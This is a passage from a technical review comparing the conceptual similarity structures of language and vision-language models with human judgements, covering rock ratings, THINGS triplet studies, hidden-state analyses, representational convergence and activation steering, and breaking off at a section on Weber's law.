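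GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for the difference between red and green. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions and rotated it to fit the human one, the correlation for hue rose to about 0.80, which showed that the information about hue was present. A tester who looked only at eight dimensions might have concluded that the model largely ignored hue.

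Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict the results of a separate experiment, in which people had learned to sort 120 rocks into 10 categories. They relied on an established theory, the generalized context model, which assumes that people classify a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. The similarity of two rocks falls with their distance on the map, as exp(−*c* · *d*). If S(*i*, *J*) is the total similarity of rock *i* to the examples of category *J*, the probability that a person chooses *J* is

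P(*J* | *i*) = (1 − ε) · S(*i*, *J*)ᵞ / Σ_K S(*i*, *K*)ᵞ + ε / 10

where ε is the share of pure guesses and γ controls how strongly people favour the best match. Suppose a rock has a total similarity of 3 to one category, 1 to another and almost none to the rest. Leaving guesses aside, people choose the better match 75% of the time if γ is 1 and 90% if it is 2.

This model explained 83.5% of the variation in people's choices with the human map, 89.5% with GPT-4o's map and 86.0% with Llama 4 Scout's. The other two vision-language models that the researchers tested this way did worse than the human map, at about 75%, and a conventional image classifier reached only 55.0%. When the researchers added five more properties rated by people and let the model weight each dimension separately, GPT-4o's advantage over the human map almost disappeared (92.8% against 92.1%).

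Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ratings are a "denoised" version of human perception. This is plausible because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, whereas GPT-4o rated every pair by the same procedure. GPT-4o cannot simply have repeated written descriptions of rocks, because these could not have specified how light or shiny the stone in each photograph was.

GPT-4o could, however, have used what it had learned from text about geology in a less obvious way. If it recognised two rocks as granite, it might have rated them as more alike than they looked, which would have helped its map predict how people sort rocks into geological categories. The prompt specified visual similarity, but the model may still have used this knowledge. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that models may take shortcuts and that matching dimensions do not prove that a model relies on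 the same visual features as people. Comparing GPT-4o's ratings with a larger set of human ratings could show whether it overrates the similarity of rocks that belong to the same type but look different.

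## Experiments with triplet choices

With triplet choices, people and models don't have to turn an impression into a number. Their answers are also easy to compare, and many of the studies that compare them use the same collection of human choices as their standard.

### The THINGS data

THINGS is a database of 1,854 objects, with photographs of each. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people, who judged the objects from photographs.

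These choices cover less than 1% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. The map that the researchers fitted to them with SPoSE has 66 dimensions. Their earlier map, which used about a third as many choices, has 49. The extra data separated properties that the earlier map had mixed, such as being green and being a plant. The number of dimensions also depends on the method, since Mahner and colleagues used a different one and predicted the choices almost as well with 35. We therefore can't take 66 as the number of properties that people consider.

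No map can predict every choice, because people disagree. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Suppose 60% of people pick the flamingo because it is the only living thing, 30% pick the suit because the other two move, and 10% pick the car. The best possible prediction, "flamingo", is right only 60% of the time. The noise ceiling is the average of this best score over many triplets:

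ceiling = (1/*N*) Σₜ max(*p*ₜ₁, *p*ₜ₂, *p*ₜ₃)

Here *N* is the number of triplets, and *p*ₜ₁, *p*ₜ₂ and *p*ₜ₃ are the shares of people who pick each object in triplet *t*. Hebart and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 67.67% from one set of repeated triplets and 68.74% from another. Guessing gives 33.33%, only about 35 percentage points below the ceiling, so a score of 51% is about halfway between the two. The 66-dimensional map predicts 64.13% of choices, which is almost nine-tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

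The ceiling is a stricter standard than agreement with another person. In the example, the ceiling is 60%, but two people chosen at random agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). With a ceiling of 68%, two people could agree on average anywhere from 51% to 68% of the time. A model that scores in the low fifties might therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with one another.

When participants saw a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, they gave the same answer 86% of the time. Some may have remembered their first answer, but the gap between 86% and 68% suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people rather than carelessness.

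### Maps from two early models

Du and colleagues applied the same approach to two models. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, identify them as ChatGPT-3.5, which worked only with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepted images. Both date from 2022 or 2023, so the results come from models now several generations old.

Many of the 66 dimensions in the models' maps were easy to interpret. Some corresponded to categories, such as "animal-related", and others to visual properties, such as "fine-grained pattern". The objects also formed clusters like those in the human map. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), the multimodal models were more consistent with human choices than the text-only ones.

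The maps also matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond strongly to bodies, faces and places. This is independent evidence that the maps capture something people share, but the match may not require a detailed map. A map that only separated animals from buildings and tools would probably also match this activity to some extent. The models' maps had the same number of dimensions as the human one, but this means little because another method needs about half as many for the human data.

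### A comparison of 77 models

Two models are too few to determine which features of a model are associated with a human-like map. Studdiford and colleagues therefore collected 35,000 choices from each of 77 open-weight models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters. The 128 objects varied in familiarity, size, and whether they were alive or made by people. In each prompt, the researchers named three objects, asked which of two was most similar to the third, and told the model to respond only with the item's name. For base models, they added "Answer:" at the end.

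Each model's score is its Procrustes *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match with the human map. The highest score was 0.492, for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and the lowest was 0.025, for GPT-J, a base model from 2021. The table shows how the scores varied with the models' main features, first separately and then in a regression that included all of them.

| Feature | On its own | With the other features held constant |
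|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher scores (*t* = 5.11) | +0.13 |
| Width of the layers that process each token separately | *r* = 0.40 | +0.049 |
| Length of the hidden-state vectors | *r* = 0.54 | +0.048 |
| Longest text the model accepts | *r* = 0.35 | +0.042 |
| Number of attention heads, which pass information between tokens | *r* = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Training on images as well as text | No effect | −0.102 |
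| Number of parameters | *r* = 0.45 | Not significant |
| Amount of training text | *r* = 0.33 | Not significant |

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, and it was again a strong predictor when the researchers repeated the experiment with 213 emotion words. Nineteen of the 20 highest-scoring models were tuned. Size mattered much less among them. The tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.438, 0.431 and 0.460.

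The negative effect of image training is weak evidence that such training does harm, because the study included few multimodal models and the effect was barely significant. It also does not contradict the earlier finding that a multimodal model came closer to people. Studdiford and colleagues gave every model only the names of the objects, so the multimodal models could not use their ability to process images.

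The human participants, by contrast, had seen photographs, which made clear what an ambiguous word meant. In the study's list, "bow" is a knot with two loops, but a model that reads only the word could reasonably interpret it as a weapon or a violin bow. Words with several meanings fit the human map less well, while concrete objects and typical members of their category fit it better.

Studdiford and colleagues also compared versions of the same model to see when in training the improvement occurs. The average score rose from 0.269 for base models to 0.333 after training on example answers and 0.372 after training on preferences between answers. After a final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, it was 0.360. These averages are less informative than they look, partly because the Llama figures are probably mislabelled. The 0.358 listed for the base version of Llama 3.1 is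 identical to the score in the full ranking for Tülu 3, a fully trained model built on Llama. Among the other models, the clearest improvement was in the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose score rose at every stage, from 0.299 to 0.414. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the last stage lowered the score from 0.357 to 0.241.

### GPT-5.4 and the limits of the measure

If more capable models have more human-like concepts, their triplet scores should rise with their scores on standard tests. Studdiford and colleagues found correlations ranging from 0.36 for a test of multi-step reasoning about stories to 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult tasks. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to get a rough upper limit on how human-like a map could be. GPT-5.4 has a reported score of 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet some open models that scored much lower had maps closer to the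 human one. FastText, an older method of the same kind as GloVe, also did surprisingly well.

The result shows that the measure captures how closely a model resembles people, which is different from the quality of its concepts. For instance, the study lists "sea urchin" under food, but a zoologist might place it closer to a snail than to a quiche, and a model that did the same would lose points. FastText's score, like GloVe's on similarity ratings, suggests that a model can match people closely without reasoning or detailed knowledge of the objects.

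Technical factors may also have lowered GPT-5.4's score. The crowd-kernel method may work poorly for a very consistent model, and the prompt allowed no reasoning before the answer. The study reports no score for a second map made from other people's choices, so it is unclear whether 0.49 is mediocre or close to the best any system could achieve. Comparing maps made from two halves of the human data would provide that score.

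The measure also does little to distinguish the better open models from one another. The top 20 all lie between 0.40 and 0.49, while the full range starts near zero. Much of the correlation with benchmarks may therefore come from the difference between models that could do the task and models that could barely do it.

### Poor concepts or poor instruction-following

That difference is a problem for the whole approach, because a model that follows instructions badly can look as if it has poor concepts. Suppose a model's concepts would lead it to the human choice on 90% of triplets, but it responds to the question only 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random. It will match people on 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66% of triplets. A model that answers every question properly, but whose concepts lead it to the human choice only 66% of the time, would get the same score.

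Studdiford and colleagues interpret the effect of instruction tuning as a change in the models' representations. They point out that their measure correlates with both BIG-Bench Hard (0.74) and IFEval, a test of following instructions (0.68), although these two tests correlate only 0.44 with each other. The three figures do suggest that more than instruction-following is involved. But they also allow a calculation of how strongly the triplet score (*A*) is related to IFEval (*I*) among models with equal scores on BIG-Bench Hard (*B*):

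*r*(*A*, *I* given *B*) = (*r*_AI − *r*_AB · *r*_IB) / √((1 − *r*_AB²)(1 − *r*_IB²)) = 0.59

How well a model follows instructions is therefore closely associated with how human-like its map appears, even after controlling for its performance on hard tasks.

Researchers can use hidden states to separate the two explanations, because they can read them without the model having to answer anything. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states and answers in 32 models with up to 9 billion parameters. It used 2,539 word triplets, and for each one at least 17 people had said which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For the hidden states, the model's "choice" was the word whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's vector. The score is the share of triplets on which the choice matched the human majority. Guessing gives 0.50,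 and the average person scores 0.82.

| Instruction-tuned model | Hidden states (best layer) | Answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM, 450 million parameters | 0.81 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.80 | 0.44 | 4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Phi 3.5 mini, 3.8 billion | 0.77 | 0.78 | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2% |
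| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.82 | 0.83 | 3% |

The hidden states of even the smallest models matched people about as well as a typical person does. The models' answers reached that level only in the largest models and the smaller Phi 3.5 mini. Discarding invalid answers would not fix the small models' poor results, because the smallest Qwen and Llama models nearly always named one of the two words but did no better than chance.

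Some models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to check what instruction tuning changed. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, tuning raised the score for the map drawn from the model's choices from 0.178 to 0.440, but the score for its hidden states rose only from 0.77 to 0.82. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the map's score rose from 0.126 to 0.321 and the hidden states' score from 0.77 to 0.79. Most of the apparent improvement in these two models' concepts was probably an improvement in answering the question. In Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the hidden states' score rose more, from 0.66 to 0.79, while the map's score rose from 0.104 to 0.459, so tuning may also have changed how the model encodes the words.

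The hidden-state scores are somewhat inflated, because Linhardt and colleagues report the best of many layers for each model. Equal scores also do not prove that a model's answers come from the hidden states measured. If the answers and the hidden states each match the human majority on 79% of triplets, they could still disagree with each other on up to 42%. Either can also fail to match the majority for reasons that have little to do with poor concepts. Most people said that "meow" was closer in meaning to "cat" than "rat" was, but in every base model the hidden states for "rat" were closer to those for "cat". People apparently chose the word they associate with cats, while the models' vectors grouped the two animals together.

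### Concepts from predicting text

Researchers can also study a base model's concepts through the task it was trained for, continuing text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave base models a list of descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description. For example, the correct continuation of "Earth's natural satellite" would be "moon". The main model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, produced the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. The researchers recorded its hidden states for each description and used them as its representation of the concept.

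The similarity structure of the concepts stabilized as the number of examples grew. With 24 examples, it correlated 0.97 with the structure obtained from 120. Among the other models tested, those with a structure closer to Llama's scored higher on a range of language and reasoning tests (a rank correlation of 0.83). This suggests that the structure is related to what models can do, although larger and better-trained models would be expected both to have a structure closer to Llama's and to score higher on the tests.

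On the THINGS triplets, Llama's hidden states predicted 52.4% of human choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText. Llama's score was a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling, although the model had no instruction tuning and had not been trained on images. The representations did better at estimating people's ratings of single properties, such as an animal's speed or size. Across 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median correlation between the estimates and people's ratings was 0.82.

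The errors on the triplets were concentrated where people had relied on colour or texture. Brain scans of three people looking at the objects showed a similar gap. Llama's representations predicted activity across much of the visual system, but the map built from human choices explained more of the activity in the regions that process an image first. Xu and colleagues note that blind people, who learn about colour mainly through language and inference, also differ from sighted people in what they know about it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), by a different group, Xu, Peng and colleagues, compares people and models on about 4,442 words and points to the same limit.

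These results show that predicting text can produce much of the human similarity structure, and that a poor map built from a base model's answers is not evidence that the model lacks that structure. They do not show that a model uses the structure when it answers a question, and the researchers warn that ordinary text generation may not use it.

### Answering at once or reasoning first

Instruction-following remains a problem in newer models that can process images. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 30 such models the THINGS task with photographs. None of the seven open models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, did better than guessing. Ten of the 23 closed models did better than any of the 15 image-processing networks they were compared with. The researchers calculated those networks' choices directly from their internal vectors. They infer that the way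 the open models' visual components organise objects has little effect on the models' answers.

The most direct test keeps the model the same and changes only how it answers. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 453,642 THINGS triplets to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that accept images. In one condition, the model had to answer immediately with a letter, and in another it reasoned step by step first. They then trained each model on human choices accompanied by written reasons.

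| Qwen3-VL | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | After training on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

When the largest model reasoned before answering, its score rose from about a tenth of the way between guessing and the ceiling to more than six-tenths. Reasoning also reversed the ranking of the three models, moving the largest from least to most human-like. A researcher who had asked only for immediate answers would have concluded that larger models have less human-like concepts.

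Reasoning may have let the models use knowledge they already had, or it may have produced comparisons that the network does not otherwise make. The letters that label the options may also be an obstacle. *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) used THINGS objects in a different task, in which a model had to choose the phrase that best conveyed a hidden pair of objects to a listener. When the options had labels, as in a standard multiple-choice test, the models' choices carried no measurable information about the content.

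Without labels, the choices of all seven models depended reliably on the objects, but in eight of 21 combinations of model and scoring rule, they were no closer to a sensible strategy than random picks. Checking that a model responds to the items is therefore not enough to show that it is doing the intended task. Triplets with an obvious answer would be a better check, like the simple questions psychologists use to identify participants who are not paying attention.

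Poor instruction-following does not explain the whole gap between models and people. After training on human choices, the Qwen models had learned what the task required, but they still matched only about 57% of choices, while the 66-dimensional human map predicts 64%. Part of this gap may come from the training method, which attributed each choice to a single property even when people had probably weighed several. E and colleagues also tried naming that property in the prompt of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. Its score fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, so a missing hint about what people had noticed was not the model's only problem.

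## Comparing behaviour with internal activations

A language model's answers and its hidden states can each agree with people on most triplets and still often disagree with each other, so researchers have to compare the two directly to find out how much the answers reveal about the hidden states. Psychologists can rarely do this with people, because brain scanners give only a coarse record of activity and no participant could answer enough questions. Schiekiera and colleagues put about 2.2 million questions to each of eight language models. At five seconds a question, one person would need more than four months of continuous answering. The researchers could also record the models' hidden states at every layer, and believe they were the first to compare a model's similarity structure with its own hidden states in this way.

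### Two tasks and four contexts

The eight models are instruction-tuned and have 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each of over 17.5 million trials, a model responded to a cue by either picking two of 16 candidates (forced choice) or writing five words of its own (free association). Each task gave one similarity matrix per model for the same 5,000 common English nouns.

Only 85.3% of the first forced-choice answers followed the rules. When a model broke them, for example by naming a word that was not on the list, the researchers pointed out the mistake and let it try again, which raised the share to 96.2%. These retries make it less likely that a model's failure to follow instructions will be mistaken for a difference in its concepts.

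The hidden states also required a decision, because a model computes a different vector for "violin" at each layer and in each context. Schiekiera and colleagues recorded every noun in four contexts:

- 50 sentences from web pages, with the 50 vectors averaged
- the question "What is the meaning of the word violin?"
- the instructions for the forced-choice task, without the candidates
- the instructions for the free-association task

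For every context and layer, they calculated how similar each noun's vector was to every other noun's. They then used RSA to compare these similarities with the ones from the model's answers.

They also needed to know how well someone could predict a model's hidden states without testing that model at all. For this they used three baselines: FastText word vectors, the older language model BERT, and a cross-model consensus. The consensus for a model *m* is

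Consensusₘ(*i*, *j*) = average cosine similarity of nouns *i* and *j* over all layers of the other seven models

### What the answers recovered

The table shows how closely each source matched the models' hidden states. The correlations are averages over models, layers and contexts. The other columns give the share of a noun's 5 or 200 nearest neighbours that were the same in the source and the hidden states.

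| Source | Correlation | Shared neighbours (of 5) | Shared neighbours (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | Below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Chance | About 0 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

Forced choice did much better than FastText, so the models' answers contain information about their hidden states that general word-use statistics lack. Free association did no better than FastText, which the researchers attribute to its responses overlapping little. The gap between the two tasks was widest for abstract nouns, such as words about thinking.

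Open-ended answers can reflect internal states, despite the poor result for free association. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) had five small models list animals. Like people, the models named several animals from one category, such as sea animals, before switching to another. For four of the models, the researchers translated the hidden states into the words those states made most likely. A switch was more probable when the 25 most likely words included fewer unnamed animals from the current category. Adding a direction for another category to the hidden states also made the models switch to that category. Free association may have done poorly because a few hundred scattered words per cue are too noisy to map 5,000 nouns.

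Schiekiera and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers add anything to the baselines. They predicted the similarity of two nouns in the hidden states, *h*ᵢⱼ, from all five sources:

*h*ᵢⱼ ≈ β₀ + β₁FastTextᵢⱼ + β₂BERTᵢⱼ + β₃Consensusᵢⱼ + β₄Forcedᵢⱼ + β₅Freeᵢⱼ

They estimated the weights from pairs among 4,000 of the nouns and tested the predictions on pairs among the other 1,000. The three baselines alone explained 56.9% of the variation. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. Adding both tasks gave 58.7%, slightly less than adding forced choice alone, which can happen when a model is tested on words it was not fitted to.

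The correlation of 0.43 and the gain of 2.2 points are compatible because they measure different things. A correlation of 0.43 on its own corresponds to about 18% of the variation (0.43² = 0.185). If forced choice adds only 2.2 points to the baselines, the baselines already predict nearly nine-tenths of what it reveals. This calculation is rough because both figures are averages over many conditions. Suppose, for example, that every model places "violin" near "cello". A tester who learns this from one model's answers has found a real feature of its hidden states, but would have found the same feature in any of the others. The answers reveal something specific to that model only where it differs from the rest, for instance by placing "violin" unusually close to "funeral".

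From the forced-choice similarities of a single noun, a simple classifier could identify which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time. The figure was 58.7% for free association, and chance was 12.5%. Schiekiera and colleagues see forced choice as carrying structure specific to each model. However, models may also differ in how they handle the task, for example in how often they pick words near the start of the list. Such habits would help to identify a model without revealing how it encodes nouns.

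The comparison with the consensus is also somewhat biased against behaviour. The consensus comes from other models' hidden states for the same nouns in the same contexts, so any quirks of those contexts affect both the consensus and the target. The 2.2 points measure what behaviour adds when a researcher already has the hidden states of seven similar models.

### A structure common to many models

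The strength of the consensus fits the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models have different designs or learn from different kinds of data.

Ramidi and Scharp review evidence that models share a structure, including an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues. In it, an algorithm matched categories in an image model with words in a language model without seeing any correct pairs. It chose the matching that made the distances between categories agree best with the distances between words. This method classified images into ten categories with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure but reject the conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The structure could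 also come from the methods used to build the models, from the way human brains process information, or from the environments in which people produce all the data. A simpler explanation may be enough for the eight models of Schiekiera and colleagues, since these models probably learned from much of the same web text.

Some of the evidence for convergence is also an artefact of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger models can seem more alike than they are:

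- Larger models have longer hidden-state vectors. For measures such as CKA, the score of two unrelated systems grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the length of the vectors and *n* is the number of items.
- Larger models have more layers. Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a model with 32 layers and one with 40 offer 1,280 pairs. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

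To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one system many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They set scores that shuffled data could easily produce to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match is still 1. With a threshold of 0.5 and a linear scale, for example, a raw score of 0.6 would become 0.2.

After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of the whole structure disappeared. Items still tended to have the same nearest neighbours across models, but the distances to those neighbours no longer matched. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the local and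 global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the difference between their results hard to interpret.

The main correlations from Schiekiera and colleagues average over layers, so a search for the best layer cannot have inflated them. Their neighbour results are also sound. The overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), which gives the last row of the table above. The consensus shares about half of a noun's five nearest neighbours with the model being tested. These results are good evidence that the eight models have much in common, but they provide little evidence about whether models converge as they improve, because all eight are similar in size.

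A correlation over all pairs can also depend heavily on one broad property. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, compared word vectors with people's odd-one-out choices among 40 German nouns. The match fell substantially when they removed the part of the vectors that a word's concreteness could predict, but not when they did the same for its frequency, length or spelling. They had chosen the nouns to vary in concreteness, which probably made the effect larger. Still, some of the 0.43 correlation for forced choice may come from coarse divisions, such as between objects and ideas. Neighbour overlap is less prone to this problem, and on that measure forced choice does only slightly better than FastText.

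### Which hidden states count as the target

How closely a model's forced-choice answers agree with its hidden states depends on where researchers take the hidden states from, so hidden states don't provide a single standard for judging behaviour.

| Context of the noun | Forced choice | Free association | Consensus | Depth of best match with forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 web sentences, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.57 | About 72% |
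| Question about its meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.79–0.80 | About 30% |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.79–0.80 | About 30% |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.79–0.80 | About 30% |

The depths are averages, on a scale from 0% at the input to 100% at the output. The 30% is an average across the last three contexts. For individual models, the average correlation with forced choice ranged from 0.08 (Qwen 2.5 with the web sentences) to 0.55 (Gemma 2 with the forced-choice instructions).

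None of these contexts is the correct one. The web sentences are closest to how a model normally encounters a noun, but averaging over them blends the word's different senses and topics. The other three contexts focus the model on the word itself, as the tasks do. The higher correlations may show that behaviour is a better guide to how a model encodes a noun it has been asked about than to how it encodes the same noun in ordinary text.

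The results also depend on how the activations are processed. When the researchers did not subtract the average vector before calculating similarities, the gain from forced choice shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4. The gain also varied widely between conditions, reaching 15.9 points for Gemma 2 with the web sentences. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) adds that a model's similarity structure can change with how the model splits words into tokens and with whether a category is represented by its name or by an average of its members. No particular measure is guaranteed in advance to correspond to a psychologically important structure.

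The definition of distance can change how closely a model's activations appear to match its behaviour. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the hidden states for all questions with the same answer, and did the same with the probabilities the model gave to each day. In both cases the days formed a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. Distances measured along the two loops correlated at 0.99. Measuring straight-line distances between the hidden states instead lowered the correlation to 0.89. For months, the same change lowered it from 0.89 to 0.53.

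Cosine similarity doesn't account for curves of this kind, so Schiekiera and colleagues may have underestimated how much can be learned from the answers. But days and months have a simple order, and it isn't clear that 5,000 nouns lie on a surface simple enough for the same correction.

### Changing the hidden states

A correlation cannot show that the measured hidden states produce the model's answers. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore call for experiments that alter specific activations and check whether the similarity structure changes as predicted. For example, a researcher could move a model's hidden states for "violin" towards those for "hammer", predict how often the model should now choose "hammer" over "cello" as more similar to "violin", and compare the prediction with its choices. Nobody appears to have published this test for similarity judgements, but several studies from 2026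 come close.

The nearest is by Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They found directions in the hidden states for 32 scales, such as ugly to beautiful and hard to soft, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites for each. The positions of 360 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings at between about 0.3 and just over 0.8. They then pushed a word's hidden state **w** along one scale:

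**w**′ = **w** + α‖**w**‖**f**

Here ‖**w**‖ is the length of **w**, **f** is a direction of length 1, and α was 0.33. The push also moves the word along any other scale **g**, by α‖**w**‖cos(**f**, **g**). If the cosine between "beautiful" and "soft" were 0.5, making "piano" more beautiful would also move it towards "soft" by about a sixth of its vector's length.

That much follows from geometry alone. The researchers tested whether the model's answers would shift too, by asking whether it associated the word more with "soft" or "hard". They did, and the side effects were larger for scales with higher cosines. Because the researchers altered only the word's own tokens, they were not simply forcing the model to say "soft". This is good evidence that the measured directions influence forced-choice answers, though the model placed one word on a scale rather than judging which of two words was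 closer to a third.

Wurgaft and colleagues also shifted the model's hidden state step by step from one day's to another's. When they followed the loop, the model's answers passed through the days in order, but when they took a straight line, its probabilities jumped between days that are not adjacent. They then searched for hidden states that would make the answers change in the natural order, and the path they found resembled the loop more than a straight line. The link between internal structure and behaviour therefore holds in both directions. But they used layer 28 of 32, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so a close match with its output is less surprising than it would be in a middle layer.

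Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used training to change models' internal structure. Their models learned by trial and error whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words. Occasionally, all the correct answers switched without warning. A model that has learned that the answers switch together needs only one mistake to reverse the others, while one that has memorised each word separately must relearn them all. They trained models so that the difference between the two sets of correct answers pointed in the same direction in the hidden states for every word. The share of sessions in which the models generalised from one mistake rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. But training changes many things in a network at once, so this method is less precise than altering a hidden state directly.

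Other experiments have found structure that has little effect on behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied how earlier gains and losses affect risk-taking. It could decode from Gemma's hidden states whether a gain or loss was final, but shifting the hidden states along the direction that encoded this did not reliably change the model's choices. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), altering a direction for the number of digits changed a model's confidence strongly in early layers but hardly at all in the layers where the structure was clearest. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found selective control over predictions mainly in late layers. The tasks and methods differ too much to say which layers matter in general, but a layer that matches a model's answers well does not necessarily produce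 them.

### From small open models to closed ones

Schiekiera and colleagues argue that forced choice should in principle also work on closed models, because it tracks hidden states in models they can inspect. The method needs only text, so the practical obstacles are small. However, they measured the relationship between forced choice and hidden states in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it may not hold in much larger ones.

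Kozlowski and Boutyline found that steering had about a tenth as much effect on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as on one with 3 billion. Because the intended effects shrank along with the side effects, they attribute the drop to the larger model being harder to steer, not to its concepts being more independent. Another possible explanation is that altering a single layer matters less in a deeper network. Zeng and Wang found that larger open models generalised from one mistake more often, and that the difference between the two sets of rules was easier to read from their hidden states. Closed models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, generalised more often than the open ones, but the researchers could test only the closed models' behaviour.

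Many newer models also reason before they answer. Reasoning substantially changed the triplet choices of the Qwen vision-language models, and the hidden states for a noun in a short prompt do not include comparisons that the model works out later. The link between answers and hidden states could be weaker in such models, or researchers might have to look for it in the hidden states computed during reasoning.

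The consensus result makes closed models even harder to study. If a closed model shares the common structure, researchers could predict much of its similarity structure from open models without testing it. Its forced-choice answers would be most informative where they differ from that prediction, but without its hidden states, nobody outside the company could tell whether a difference reflects the model's concepts or its way of answering. Researchers could learn more by repeating the comparison on the largest open-weight models. Researchers already inject concepts into models with 235 and 405 billion parameters, so recording hidden states for 5,000 nouns at that scale is feasible.

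## Psychophysical experiments on number, time and distance

Numbers, durations and distances have known sizes, whereas nobody knows the correct map of 5,000 nouns. Psychologists also have an old, precise law relating the sizes of two magnitudes to how well people can tell them apart. Researchers can therefore test both a language model's hidden states and its answers against this law.

### Weber's law and the number line

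To measure a threshold, an experimenter presents pairs that differ by various amounts, repeats each pair many times and records how often the subject picks the larger item. Guessing gives 50%, so a common choice of threshold is the difference at which the subject is right 75% of the time. According to Weber's law, this difference, Δ*S*, grows in proportion to the magnitude, *S*:

Δ*S* / *S* = *k*

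The constant *k* is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 100 from 120, and 10 from 12.

A logarithmic scale would produce this pattern, because equal ratios are equal distances on it: ln 120 − ln 100 and ln 12 − ln 10 are both 0.18. If every magnitude produces an impression on such a scale with the same amount of noise, σ, Thurstone's model gives

P(correct) = Φ(ln(larger / smaller) / (σ√2))

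A subject who is right 75% of the time at a ratio of 1.2 should be right about 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of 3.

Logarithmic compression also accounts for three patterns in how quickly people pick the larger of two numbers, which Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*:

- The distance effect: people compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2.
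- The size effect: people compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9, although the difference is the same.
- The ratio effect: the time falls as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one rises.

Psychologists explain all three effects with a mental number line on which larger numbers lie closer together. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) reports that the effects become sharper as children grow older and that they also appear in networks trained only on images.

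### Substitutes for reaction time

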